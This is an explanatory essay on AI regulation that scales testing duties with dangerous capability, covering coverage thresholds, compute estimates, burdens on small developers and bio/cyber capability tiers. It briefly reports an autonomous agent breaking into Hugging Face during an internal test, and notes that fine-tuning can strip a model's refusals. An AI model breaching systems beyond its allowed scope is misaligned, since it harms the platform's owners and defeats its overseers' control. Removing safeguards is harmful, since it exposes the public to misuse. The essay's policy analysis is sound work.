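# Testing Duties for AI Models That Rise With Dangerous Capability

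## What it means to make testing depend on capability

Graduated testing is a way of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in which a developer's duties grow with the abilities of its model. The developer of a weak model has to do no more than publish its test results. If a model could seriously help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, outsiders test it before release, and the developer then releases it in stages or withholds it. Graduated testing sorts models into capability tiers, each covering a range of dangerous ability in one field, such as cyber or biology, and sets fixed duties for each tier. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model moves from one tier to the next.

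Much of the practice so far comes from companies. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve AI developers had published safety policies by December 2025, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts these policies among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

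### Models, weights and safeguards

These models get their behaviour from training, not from rules that a programmer writes. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model does some task well. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It could also summarise and translate a little, though nobody had trained it to do either. Testing matters so much in the field because developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contrasted this with carmaking, where companies do not have to worry that next year's car will turn out to have a rocket boost.

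Control over a model depends on who has its weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps them on its own servers, or on those of a licensed provider, and users send requests and get answers back. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, and the developer cannot recall them.

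Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who its users are and monitoring what they do. They restrain an ability without removing it, so President Biden's October 2023 order on AI covered models with dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards against their use (Federal Register, 2023). A dangerous-capability test likewise checks whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Because careless testing makes a strong model look weak, testers use tools, prompts and further training to bring out its full ability, which is called elicitation. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) counted any ability that someone could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

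Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available, so it depends on what those means include. In an invented example, 5 in 100 novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with search engines and textbooks, 19 in 100 with a rival company's chatbot, and 20 in 100 with the new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points against search engines and textbooks but 1 point against the chatbot. In 2023 Anthropic chose the stricter baseline, which excludes other companies' models. If the baseline included them, each developer could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

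### The ladder of duties

The lightest duty is to publish information about a model. Anthropic committed in 2023 to publishing a model card, a public document on a model's abilities, limits and test results, for every significant new model. This takes little extra work for a developer that has already run the tests, but readers have to trust the developer's account of the results.

A stricter duty requires the developer to report to an authority, which can receive details that would be unsafe to publish. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most capable models to report the results of adversarial tests and how they protected the models' weights.

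In outside testing, a government body or an independent organisation measures the model, so others don't have to rely on the developer's word. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, developers can give the federal government access to a new model for up to thirty days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the text expressly rules out reading it as a mandatory licence. The order is therefore an example of outside testing without a duty to undergo it.

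In a staged release, a small group gets the model first, and others get it once stated conditions are met. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws.

At the highest level, the developer withholds the model. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, is not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Withholding is therefore usually conditional rather than permanent. Some danger remains while a model is withheld, because the company may still use it internally and someone may steal the weights. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated these as "containment" risks, separate from deployment risks, and set security measures against them.

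The duties normally accumulate, so a developer that must submit to outside testing must still publish and report. But the burden does not rise evenly. A developer that only has to publish and report still chooses its release date. Outside testing can delay the release, and staged release and withholding limit the developer's freedom to release the model at all. Most of the political argument is about these stricter duties.

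### Where the idea came from

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have graded their precautions for decades. The American manual that defines the four biosafety levels dates from 1984, according to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department, describes the precautions at each level. Level 1, for agents that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, requires no special equipment. Level 2 adds features such as eye-washing stations and self-locking doors. At level 3, for agents that can spread through the air and kill, staff work in safety cabinets or sealed enclosures under controlled airflow. Level 4 laboratories occupy isolated zones. The United States still uses the levels, as advice, not regulation, while the World Health Organization (WHO) dropped them from its manual in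 2020.

OpenAI brought staged release to language models with GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the full model, fearing it would be used for fake news, impersonation and spam, and published a much smaller version. It published a larger version in May and shared the two largest with selected partners for study. OpenAI said it wanted to give people time to assess each version before releasing the next. Nine months after the first announcement, it released the full weights, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Most staged access today gives a few vetted users the strongest model early, so it resembles OpenAI's sharing with partners more than its public release of weaker versions first.

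Anthropic's policy of September 2023 combined the two precedents, following an idea it credited to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing arm later became METR. Its AI Safety Levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems such as chess programs and required no measures. Level 2 covered the company's models at the time and required model cards, refusal training and checks for warning signs of level 3. Level 3 required much stronger security and intensive attempts by experts to break the safeguards. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models. It acknowledged that the biosafety analogy was weak in one respect, because the top biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, while the upper AI levels described systems that nobody had built. It therefore left level 4 undefined and undertook to define it before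 training a level 3 model. In February 2026 the company made an exception to its promise to hold back, for cases where a competitor has already released a comparable model, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts its notes on the levels in an appendix.

Biden's order came six weeks after the first policy and made reporting a legal requirement, with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) as the provisional trigger. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). His administration had called the reporting duty overly burdensome, and CIO Dive describes the voluntary order of 2026 as a "striking about-face" brought on by Mythos.

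### The argument for grading

Every developer covered by a testing rule pays for the tests, but only a small number of models pose severe danger. A uniform rule strict enough for those models wastes money and time on all the rest, while a more lenient rule that suits the rest does too little about the dangerous ones.

A simple example, again with made-up numbers, gives a sense of the costs involved. Suppose a scheme covers 100 models, 4 of them dangerous, and a quick screening test costs 1 unit per model while a full outside test costs 50. Fully testing every model costs 5,000 units, of which 4,800 go on harmless models. Screening alone costs 100 units but does nothing to stop the 4 dangerous ones. Suppose regulators instead screen every model and order full tests only for those flagged. If the screening flags the 4 dangerous models and 6 harmless ones, the total cost is 100 + (10 × 50) =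 600 units, or 12% of the cost of fully testing every model.

Biden's executive order follows the same logic. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) advised clients that the order's testing and reporting duties might not affect most AI systems, because they applied only to models posing a "serious risk". It also cautioned that agencies could change the technical conditions, which might extend the duties to more systems. Some developers accept the principle too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for "proportional" risk governance.

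The saving is real, but it can also grow because the screening fails. If the screening in the example misses one of the 4 dangerous models, the total cost falls to 550 units, but a quarter of the dangerous models are released without a full test. The argument from cost therefore holds only if testers can measure danger before release, the tiers track that danger, and the duties reduce it.

### Three conditions

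Measurement is the condition in most doubt. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that tests for misuse were "fundamentally difficult" and that experts disagreed about the threats. These problems remained after more than two years of practice. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the company could not establish whether some models that came close to a threshold had crossed it, and that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. In his critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also finds that the levels produced no consensus on how risky particular models were.

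Testing can still identify a chess program as harmless and a model that breaks into well-defended networks unaided as dangerous. The difficult cases are near the thresholds, where a tiered scheme most needs an answer. Legislators must therefore decide in advance whether to treat an unclear case as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise, or as safe until it is shown to be dangerous. They must also account for developers' incentive to produce low scores when they run their own tests. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve company policies.

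Biologists have already argued over whether tiers track danger. The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* says the old classification led to the misconception that a microbe's risk group directly determines the level of laboratory it needs. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. Similarly, an AI model that is fairly safe behind filters may be dangerous without them, or once someone connects it to the right tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes the related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the scope for misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The risk can also change with a model's surroundings, and Anthropic's first policy allowed for a model to drop a level if society's defences improved.

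WHO's objection should not be overstated, however, because WHO kept graded precautions and changed what triggers them. *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), a notice from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, correctly reports that the new edition discards risk groups and biosafety levels. But the manual still has core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment, and it matches them to an assessment of the particular work. The lesson for AI is probably that a tier should set the starting point for a developer's duties, with some room to adjust them for safeguards and the form of release. The drawback is that case-by-case judgements are harder to predict than a fixed threshold and easier to influence by lobbying.

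GPT-2 is the longest completed trial of whether the duties reduce danger, but it is inconclusive. The absence of visible misuse is equally consistent with a staged release that worked and a model that was never very dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, it knew of five groups that had replicated it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two graduate students with no background in language modelling also replicated it. OpenAI had foreseen this and claimed only that withholding the weights would buy time, and how much time depends on how soon the next developer catches up.

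Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, used the same reasoning to defend dropping the automatic pause, TuttoTech reports. He argued that if one laboratory stops while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a much stronger objection to a promise that a single company makes alone than to a duty that binds all developers of comparable models. A voluntary scheme falls between the two, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that Trump's order would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials defined covered models too narrowly. It also warns that testing could create a security risk, because sensitive details of many models would collect in federal systems and attract attackers. Any benefit from the higher levels of testing therefore depends on how well the authority guards what it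 learns and which developers the scheme reaches.

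## Deciding which developers and models are covered, and who is spared

A coverage test is the rule that determines whether a scheme applies to a developer or model. It has to work before anyone has measured the model's abilities, because a regulator cannot run a full dangerous-capability test on every model to learn which ones needed it. Legislators therefore rely mostly on computing power and money, which are easier to observe.

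California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department must consider whether developers can know before training or release that the law will apply to them, whether the definitions are simple to use, and whether outsiders can verify whether a developer is covered. These criteria help make a coverage test workable, but they conflict to some extent with its purpose, which is to pick out dangerous models. A developer knows its computing budget before training begins but finds out what the model can do only afterwards.

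### The tests in use and under discussion

Training compute is the most common test for coverage. The EU uses two compute levels and lets its AI Office designate smaller models as well, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). American texts mostly use a single, higher level, which CSIS traces to President Biden's 2023 order. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's definition almost word for word. California, Illinois and New York, with its amended RAISE Act, now share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

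Other tests for coverage use financial measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, uses what the computing would cost and what the system earns. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines compute with either revenue or research spending. Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that puts the framework's ideas into legal form.

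A third approach is based on performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

| Law or proposal | Status | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties; 10^25, or designation, for heavier ones | None | CSIS |
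| California SB 53 | Law | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | AGORA |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | Illinois General Assembly |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million in compute; fine-tuned models from $10 million | None | CSIS |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill | Over $5 million in compute | Over $100 million in compute on models in 12 months | CSIS |
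| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Over $100 million in compute at US cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the technology, which it offers to others | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion AI research spending | Anthropic |
| Frontier auditing | Proposal | Within a year of the best performance | None | Brundage and colleagues |

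New York adopted the California figures late. CSIS reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act resembled SB 1047, with a $100 million cost threshold and a lower cost threshold for some smaller models. A 2025 Senate bill on federal testing also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025).

Coverage depends as much on how a scheme combines its conditions as on the figures it sets. When a law joins conditions with "and", a developer is exempt if it fails any one of them. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could spend $1 billion on training and still be exempt if the system earned $400 million. Anthropic's version accepts research spending in place of revenue, so it covers a laboratory that spends heavily on research but sells little.

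California's SB 53 covers frontier developers of any size and gives the larger ones more duties. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and must also assess and manage catastrophic risk. CSIS summarises the law as covering only models from developers with $500 million in revenue, which leaves out the smaller developers.

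Congress may cover different developers than the states do. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, also placed its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, Roll Call (2026) reports. But it added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as one of the draft's departures from the state laws.

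The revenue that counts toward the $500 million figure also differs between texts. California and Illinois count all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain counts as large. Anthropic counts only revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation. The Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the covered technology itself, so it would probably not cover the supermarket's laboratory.

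Performance is closer to what legislators care about, but it makes a less stable rule. Suppose the best benchmark score rises from 40 to 80 in a year. A model that scores 50 is then less than a year behind and falls within the scheme. If the best score rises only to 82 the next year, a new model that scores 75 is more than a year behind and falls outside the scheme, even though it is more capable than the model covered a year earlier. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

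Officials could avoid a moving threshold by setting a fixed score on a government benchmark and covering any model that scores above it. President Trump's voluntary order leaves officials to define the models it covers, so they could use such a benchmark. Anthropic's framework also allows for a capability threshold later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. But a developer could not know a model's score before training it, and would have a reason to make the model do badly. A benchmark therefore works better as a second check on models that a simpler rule already covers.

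### Working out training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it chooses in advance:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

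Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU's upper level. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's upper level but only about a third of the American level of 10^26. The larger model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American level.

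Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The developer should count only these active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters in total and 40 billion active ones takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far above the EU's upper level.

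The formula covers the main training run, so later training has to be added. California and Illinois both count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and then adds rounds of reinforcement learning that use 10^25 each. Two rounds bring the total to exactly 10^26, and the third takes it over. The developer then comes under the law because of an update to a model it may have released long before.

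Applying a test based on cost requires converting dollars into compute, which depends on prices. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a dollar buys about 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP. At that rate, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fairly close to the American compute threshold. If prices halve, $100 million buys twice as much compute, so a fixed cost threshold exempts larger models as prices fall. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security determines the market price, which makes it harder for a developer to predict whether a model will be covered.

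Outsiders can check the calculation only if they know the inputs. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the California test would cover only xAI and OpenAI in practice. That is probably too few, because the list of three omits Anthropic's Mythos Preview and developers that keep their training details secret are hard to place on such a list. Still, on these estimates the EU's upper level covers about six times as many models as the American threshold.

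### Dangerous models that the tests miss

Small specialised models are the clearest gap. Training a biology model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the EU's lowest threshold and less than a two-thousandth of the American one. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this model would have fallen below that too.

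Lowering the number would not bring such a model under the state laws. California's and Illinois's laws apply only to foundation models, which they define as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designs proteins arguably meets none of these conditions. Brundage and colleagues' definition has the same limit, and they suggest separate thresholds for particular areas of risk, any one of which would bring a model in. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered.

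Distillation creates a different problem because it gives a small model much of a large model's ability with far less compute. The developer trains the small model on the large one's outputs. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 5 × 10^24, California's definition, most naturally read, counts only the 5 × 10^24 for the small model, because it is a new model and not a modification of the large one.

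To deal with this, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS links the clause to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that purportedly cost $6 million. But the clause didn't cover small, powerful models built in other ways, and legislators dropped it. Michigan's bill instead assesses a cheap model together with everything its developer spent in the previous year, including on the experiments that led up to the final run. This approach seems sounder because it doesn't depend on a particular technique.

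Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous with very little compute. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals while barely adding to its total training compute, so a compute threshold treats the original and modified versions as almost identical.

Computation at run time does not count towards any of the training thresholds. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, or roughly one 45-millionth of its training compute. A user could let the model work a thousand times longer on a difficult problem, which it might then solve, without changing its legal status. Brundage and colleagues say that both run-time computation and reinforcement learning have become more important relative to the main training run. The state laws address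 part of this shift by counting reinforcement learning.

Revenue thresholds miss capable laboratories that sell little. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and would have only the lighter duties in California and none under the Kill Switch Act. Because California's threshold uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company whose sales jump in February would not face the fuller duties until the following January.

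The condition that a developer must offer its technology to others has a similar weakness, because it may leave out unreleased models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and asks whether the bill would apply. California's law, by contrast, applies from the start of training, and its fuller duties extend to internal use.

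European officials can cover some dangerous models below 10^25 FLOP by designating them. An early version of SB 53 would only have let California's attorney general report to the legislature that smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk; covering them would have required a new law. The final statute includes just a finding that such developers may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed". Designation is quick and can be based on evidence about a particular model. But a small developer cannot be sure in advance that it is exempt, so the power needs published criteria and an appeals process.

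### The burden on small developers and universities

SB 53 includes a finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A frontier developer below California's revenue line has to publish details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. An ordinary model card satisfies this requirement, so the extra burden is probably small.

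Outside testing is more expensive, but it's hard to put a price on it. Anthropic's framework recommends independent evaluation within six months of enactment but doesn't estimate the cost. For a sense of scale, Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people do this specialised work full-time, in non-profits and government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest of these employers, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That budget funds a whole national institute, including its research, so it can't be converted into a price per model.

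The main problem for small developers is that much of the cost of testing is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of outside tests costs $2 million. That adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run, but 40% to the cost of a $5 million run, the threshold at which Michigan's bill begins to apply. It equals 0.4% of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. The true price could be several times higher or lower, but the small developer's share would still be much larger. The delay from testing also hurts a company with one product more than a company with twenty. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might give up on launching.

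Universities have no product revenue to pay for compliance, and a research group may train one model and then disband. At the prices assumed earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, far beyond an academic budget, so the American threshold in effect exempts nearly all university work. The EU's lower level of 10^23 costs about $140,000, which a well-funded group can afford. The EU Act exempts models that serve only scientific research, and the duties at the lower level are light, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy. But a group that releases its model for general use may still need legal advice.

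Wide coverage could also make the tests worse. If a law suddenly sends hundreds of developers to a few hundred evaluators, either developers will wait longer or the quality of the tests will fall. Brundage and colleagues see a trade-off, since thresholds that create more demand for audits also encourage auditors to "churn out" poor ones. This is a good reason to begin with the few largest developers, even for those who want the law to cover more of them eventually.

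#### Cliff effects

Any fixed threshold gives developers near it a reason to stay below. A company planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by 6% and avoid SB 53 altogether. The model would hardly be worse, and the company could make up the difference by using more computation when the model runs. Companies could avoid revenue thresholds in other ways, such as moving sales to a sister company, which is why California and Illinois count affiliates' revenue.

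A developer's incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how much its duties increase there. The Kill Switch Act imposes all its duties at a single threshold. California has a small step at 10^26 FLOP and a larger one at $500 million in revenue, which a company earning that much can usually afford. More steps would make each one smaller but the law harder to follow, so two or three are probably enough.

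#### Liability for those who fine-tune

Fine-tuning raises the question of who is responsible for a model that two parties have trained. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a university laboratory uses another 10^21 FLOP to adapt it for chemistry. The adapted model's total is above the American threshold. If the law made the laboratory responsible for that total, it would take on a frontier developer's duties after adding less than 0.001% of the compute.

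California prevents this by defining a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which the laboratory has not done. Illinois's wording is shorter but seems to lead to the same result. EU law gives fine-tuners light transparency duties.

SB 1047 would have put more of the burden on the original developer by also requiring it to control derivatives of the model. A developer cannot control copies that strangers have downloaded, so such a rule would discourage developers from releasing open weights. California's solution spares both the laboratory and the company, but it leaves no one clearly answerable if the chemistry version turns out to be dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to give fine-tuners duties only when they set out to increase a dangerous ability or remove safeguards, regardless of how much compute they use.

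### Whether the rules entrench large firms

Critics suspect that leading AI companies support regulation because it will hold back their competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. The article cites Mozilla's estimate that these models were only about four months behind. Both critics accept that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but they argue that the companies should not write the rules because they also have a commercial interest.

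The companies have supported some of the laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois act, the Daily Herald reports. Anthropic also backed SB 53, but other parts of the industry opposed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, along with three other business groups that opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

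The best reply is that a law whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue does little to a start-up that earns $20 million. An earlier Anthropic proposal set the revenue line at around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, and the 2026 framework raised it to $500 million. That change favours small competitors, and Anthropic would not have made it if it wanted to burden start-ups.

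This only partly answers the charge. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the leading companies already did, while the stricter ones failed. Those companies therefore have little new to do, but a competitor that grows past $500 million in revenue has to build the same systems from scratch. The exemption also doesn't help some of the competitors Loke has in mind. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, earns far more than $500 million from its other businesses, and California's rule would count all of that revenue if one of the models passed 10^26 FLOP.

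The entrenchment argument is therefore a weak objection to thresholds that exempt small firms, but a stronger objection to the choice of duties. It is difficult to judge companies' motives from their support for mandatory audits alone. The Illinois audit costs OpenAI and Anthropic money and exposes them to scrutiny, but it would burden a newcomer that had just crossed the threshold more. Legislators can address much of the problem without determining the companies' motives, by barring developers from choosing evaluators and setting test standards.

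### Ways to lighten the load

The most obvious remedy is to exempt academic work. The Kill Switch Act excludes any entity that operates or provides its technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. At first this would make almost no difference, since hardly any such entity earns $500 million from the technology. But the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter, and the exemption would still protect universities if a later Secretary lowered the thresholds. However, danger doesn't depend on profit, and the exemption would apply in full even to a non-commercial group whose model helps people make a pathogen. It would be safer to exempt academic work from the costly duties while letting regulators designate particular models.

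Under a narrower provision in Illinois, giving others access to a model primarily for research, development or evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore share a model with a university without first publishing the report that a release requires. California's version mentions development and evaluation but not research.

Public funding addresses cost more directly. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give university researchers the hardware to run demanding tests. Anthropic's framework proposes paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry-wide levy and say that even a small one could support a large expansion of evaluation. If large developers paid most of the levy, they would cover part of the cost of testing small developers' models. Public money also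 makes evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess.

Sharing test suites would save developers the cost of each building the same tests. Suppose a good set of cyber tests costs 10 units to build and 1 unit to run. Twenty developers would spend 220 units if each built its own set, but only 30 if they shared one. Eight evaluation organisations, including METR and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to work on common standards. However, a widely shared test is easier to train for, so some questions have to stay secret. A small developer would then need a trusted body to run the test for it.

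Legal protection for good-faith research helps a different group, the people who examine models that others have built. Security researchers sometimes have to break a company's terms of use to test whether its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would shield these researchers from legal action if they follow established practice. They want the protection limited so that someone is still liable for any harm. Safe harbours may help universities more than an exemption from testing duties would, because few universities train frontier models but many study them.

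A cheap first screening test would do the most to keep costs low while covering many models, because it could reach the specialised models that compute thresholds miss. If 2 of 200 small biology models are dangerous, and the test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in twenty harmless ones, it would flag about 12 models on average, 10 of them harmless. At the prices in the earlier screening example, 1 unit for a quick test and 50 for a full one, screening all 200 models and fully testing those flagged would cost about 800 units, compared with 10,000 for testing every model fully.

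Most of the developers who went on to the full test would therefore have done nothing to deserve the expense, which is a strong argument for publicly funding that stage. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting such errors by letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. Neither measure helps with the dangerous models that the screening misses, one in ten in this example. The true miss rate could be much higher, because a quick test leaves little time for elicitation.

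## Defining capability tiers for cyber and biological risk

Once a model meets a scheme's coverage test, the regulator needs tiers with written definitions to decide how dangerous the model is and which duties its developer takes on. "Could help with biological weapons" is too vague because it also describes a university library. A usable definition specifies whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and how much difference it makes.

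### Working back from an attack

Developers usually start from a threat model, which METR describes as a plausible pathway to catastrophic harm. They name an attacker and a harm, and list the steps the attacker would have to complete. They then look for the step that stops this attacker today, and set the capability threshold at the point where a model would let the attacker complete it.

In an example with invented numbers, a small group with some scientific education wants to release a known pathogen. It has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, then a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 1% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work and a 25% chance of releasing the result effectively, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A model that made the planning flawless would raise this only to 0.125%, while a model whose coaching tripled the group's chance of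 success in the laboratory would raise it to 0.3%. The threshold should therefore concern laboratory work, and a high score on planning questions would be weak evidence of danger.

Meta's policy starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent. One is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta lists two scenarios that could lead to this outcome. Small groups might learn enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological procedures, or they might become able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. In two further outcomes, more skilled groups produce high-impact agents equivalent to known ones or develop novel ones. Google DeepMind similarly starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm, and calls this a critical capability level.

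In cyber the obstacle is often different. Skilled criminals can already break into poorly defended networks, but they are few and each attack takes time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gang's two experts attempt 10 attacks a year and succeed in 20%, or 2. With a model doing most of the work, the gang attempts 100 and succeeds in 15%, or 15. The number of victims rises more than sevenfold even though the success rate falls. A cyber threshold therefore has to reflect both how hard a target a model can break into and how much of the work it can do without people.

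Drafters can pick the wrong obstacle, and an attacker may get around the right one, for example by hiring someone with the missing skill. The method also covers only attacks that somebody has thought of.

### The companies' definitions

The table gives the biological thresholds of three large developers as METR collected them in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

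| Level | Ability that defines it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Robust safeguards before deployment, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production of a regulated or novel biological threat without people | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model |
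| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | The safeguards that Anthropic's policy requires for that threshold |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially improves the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes | The safeguards that Anthropic's policy requires for that threshold |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Security for the weights and safeguards on deployment, with conditions for halting deployment or development |

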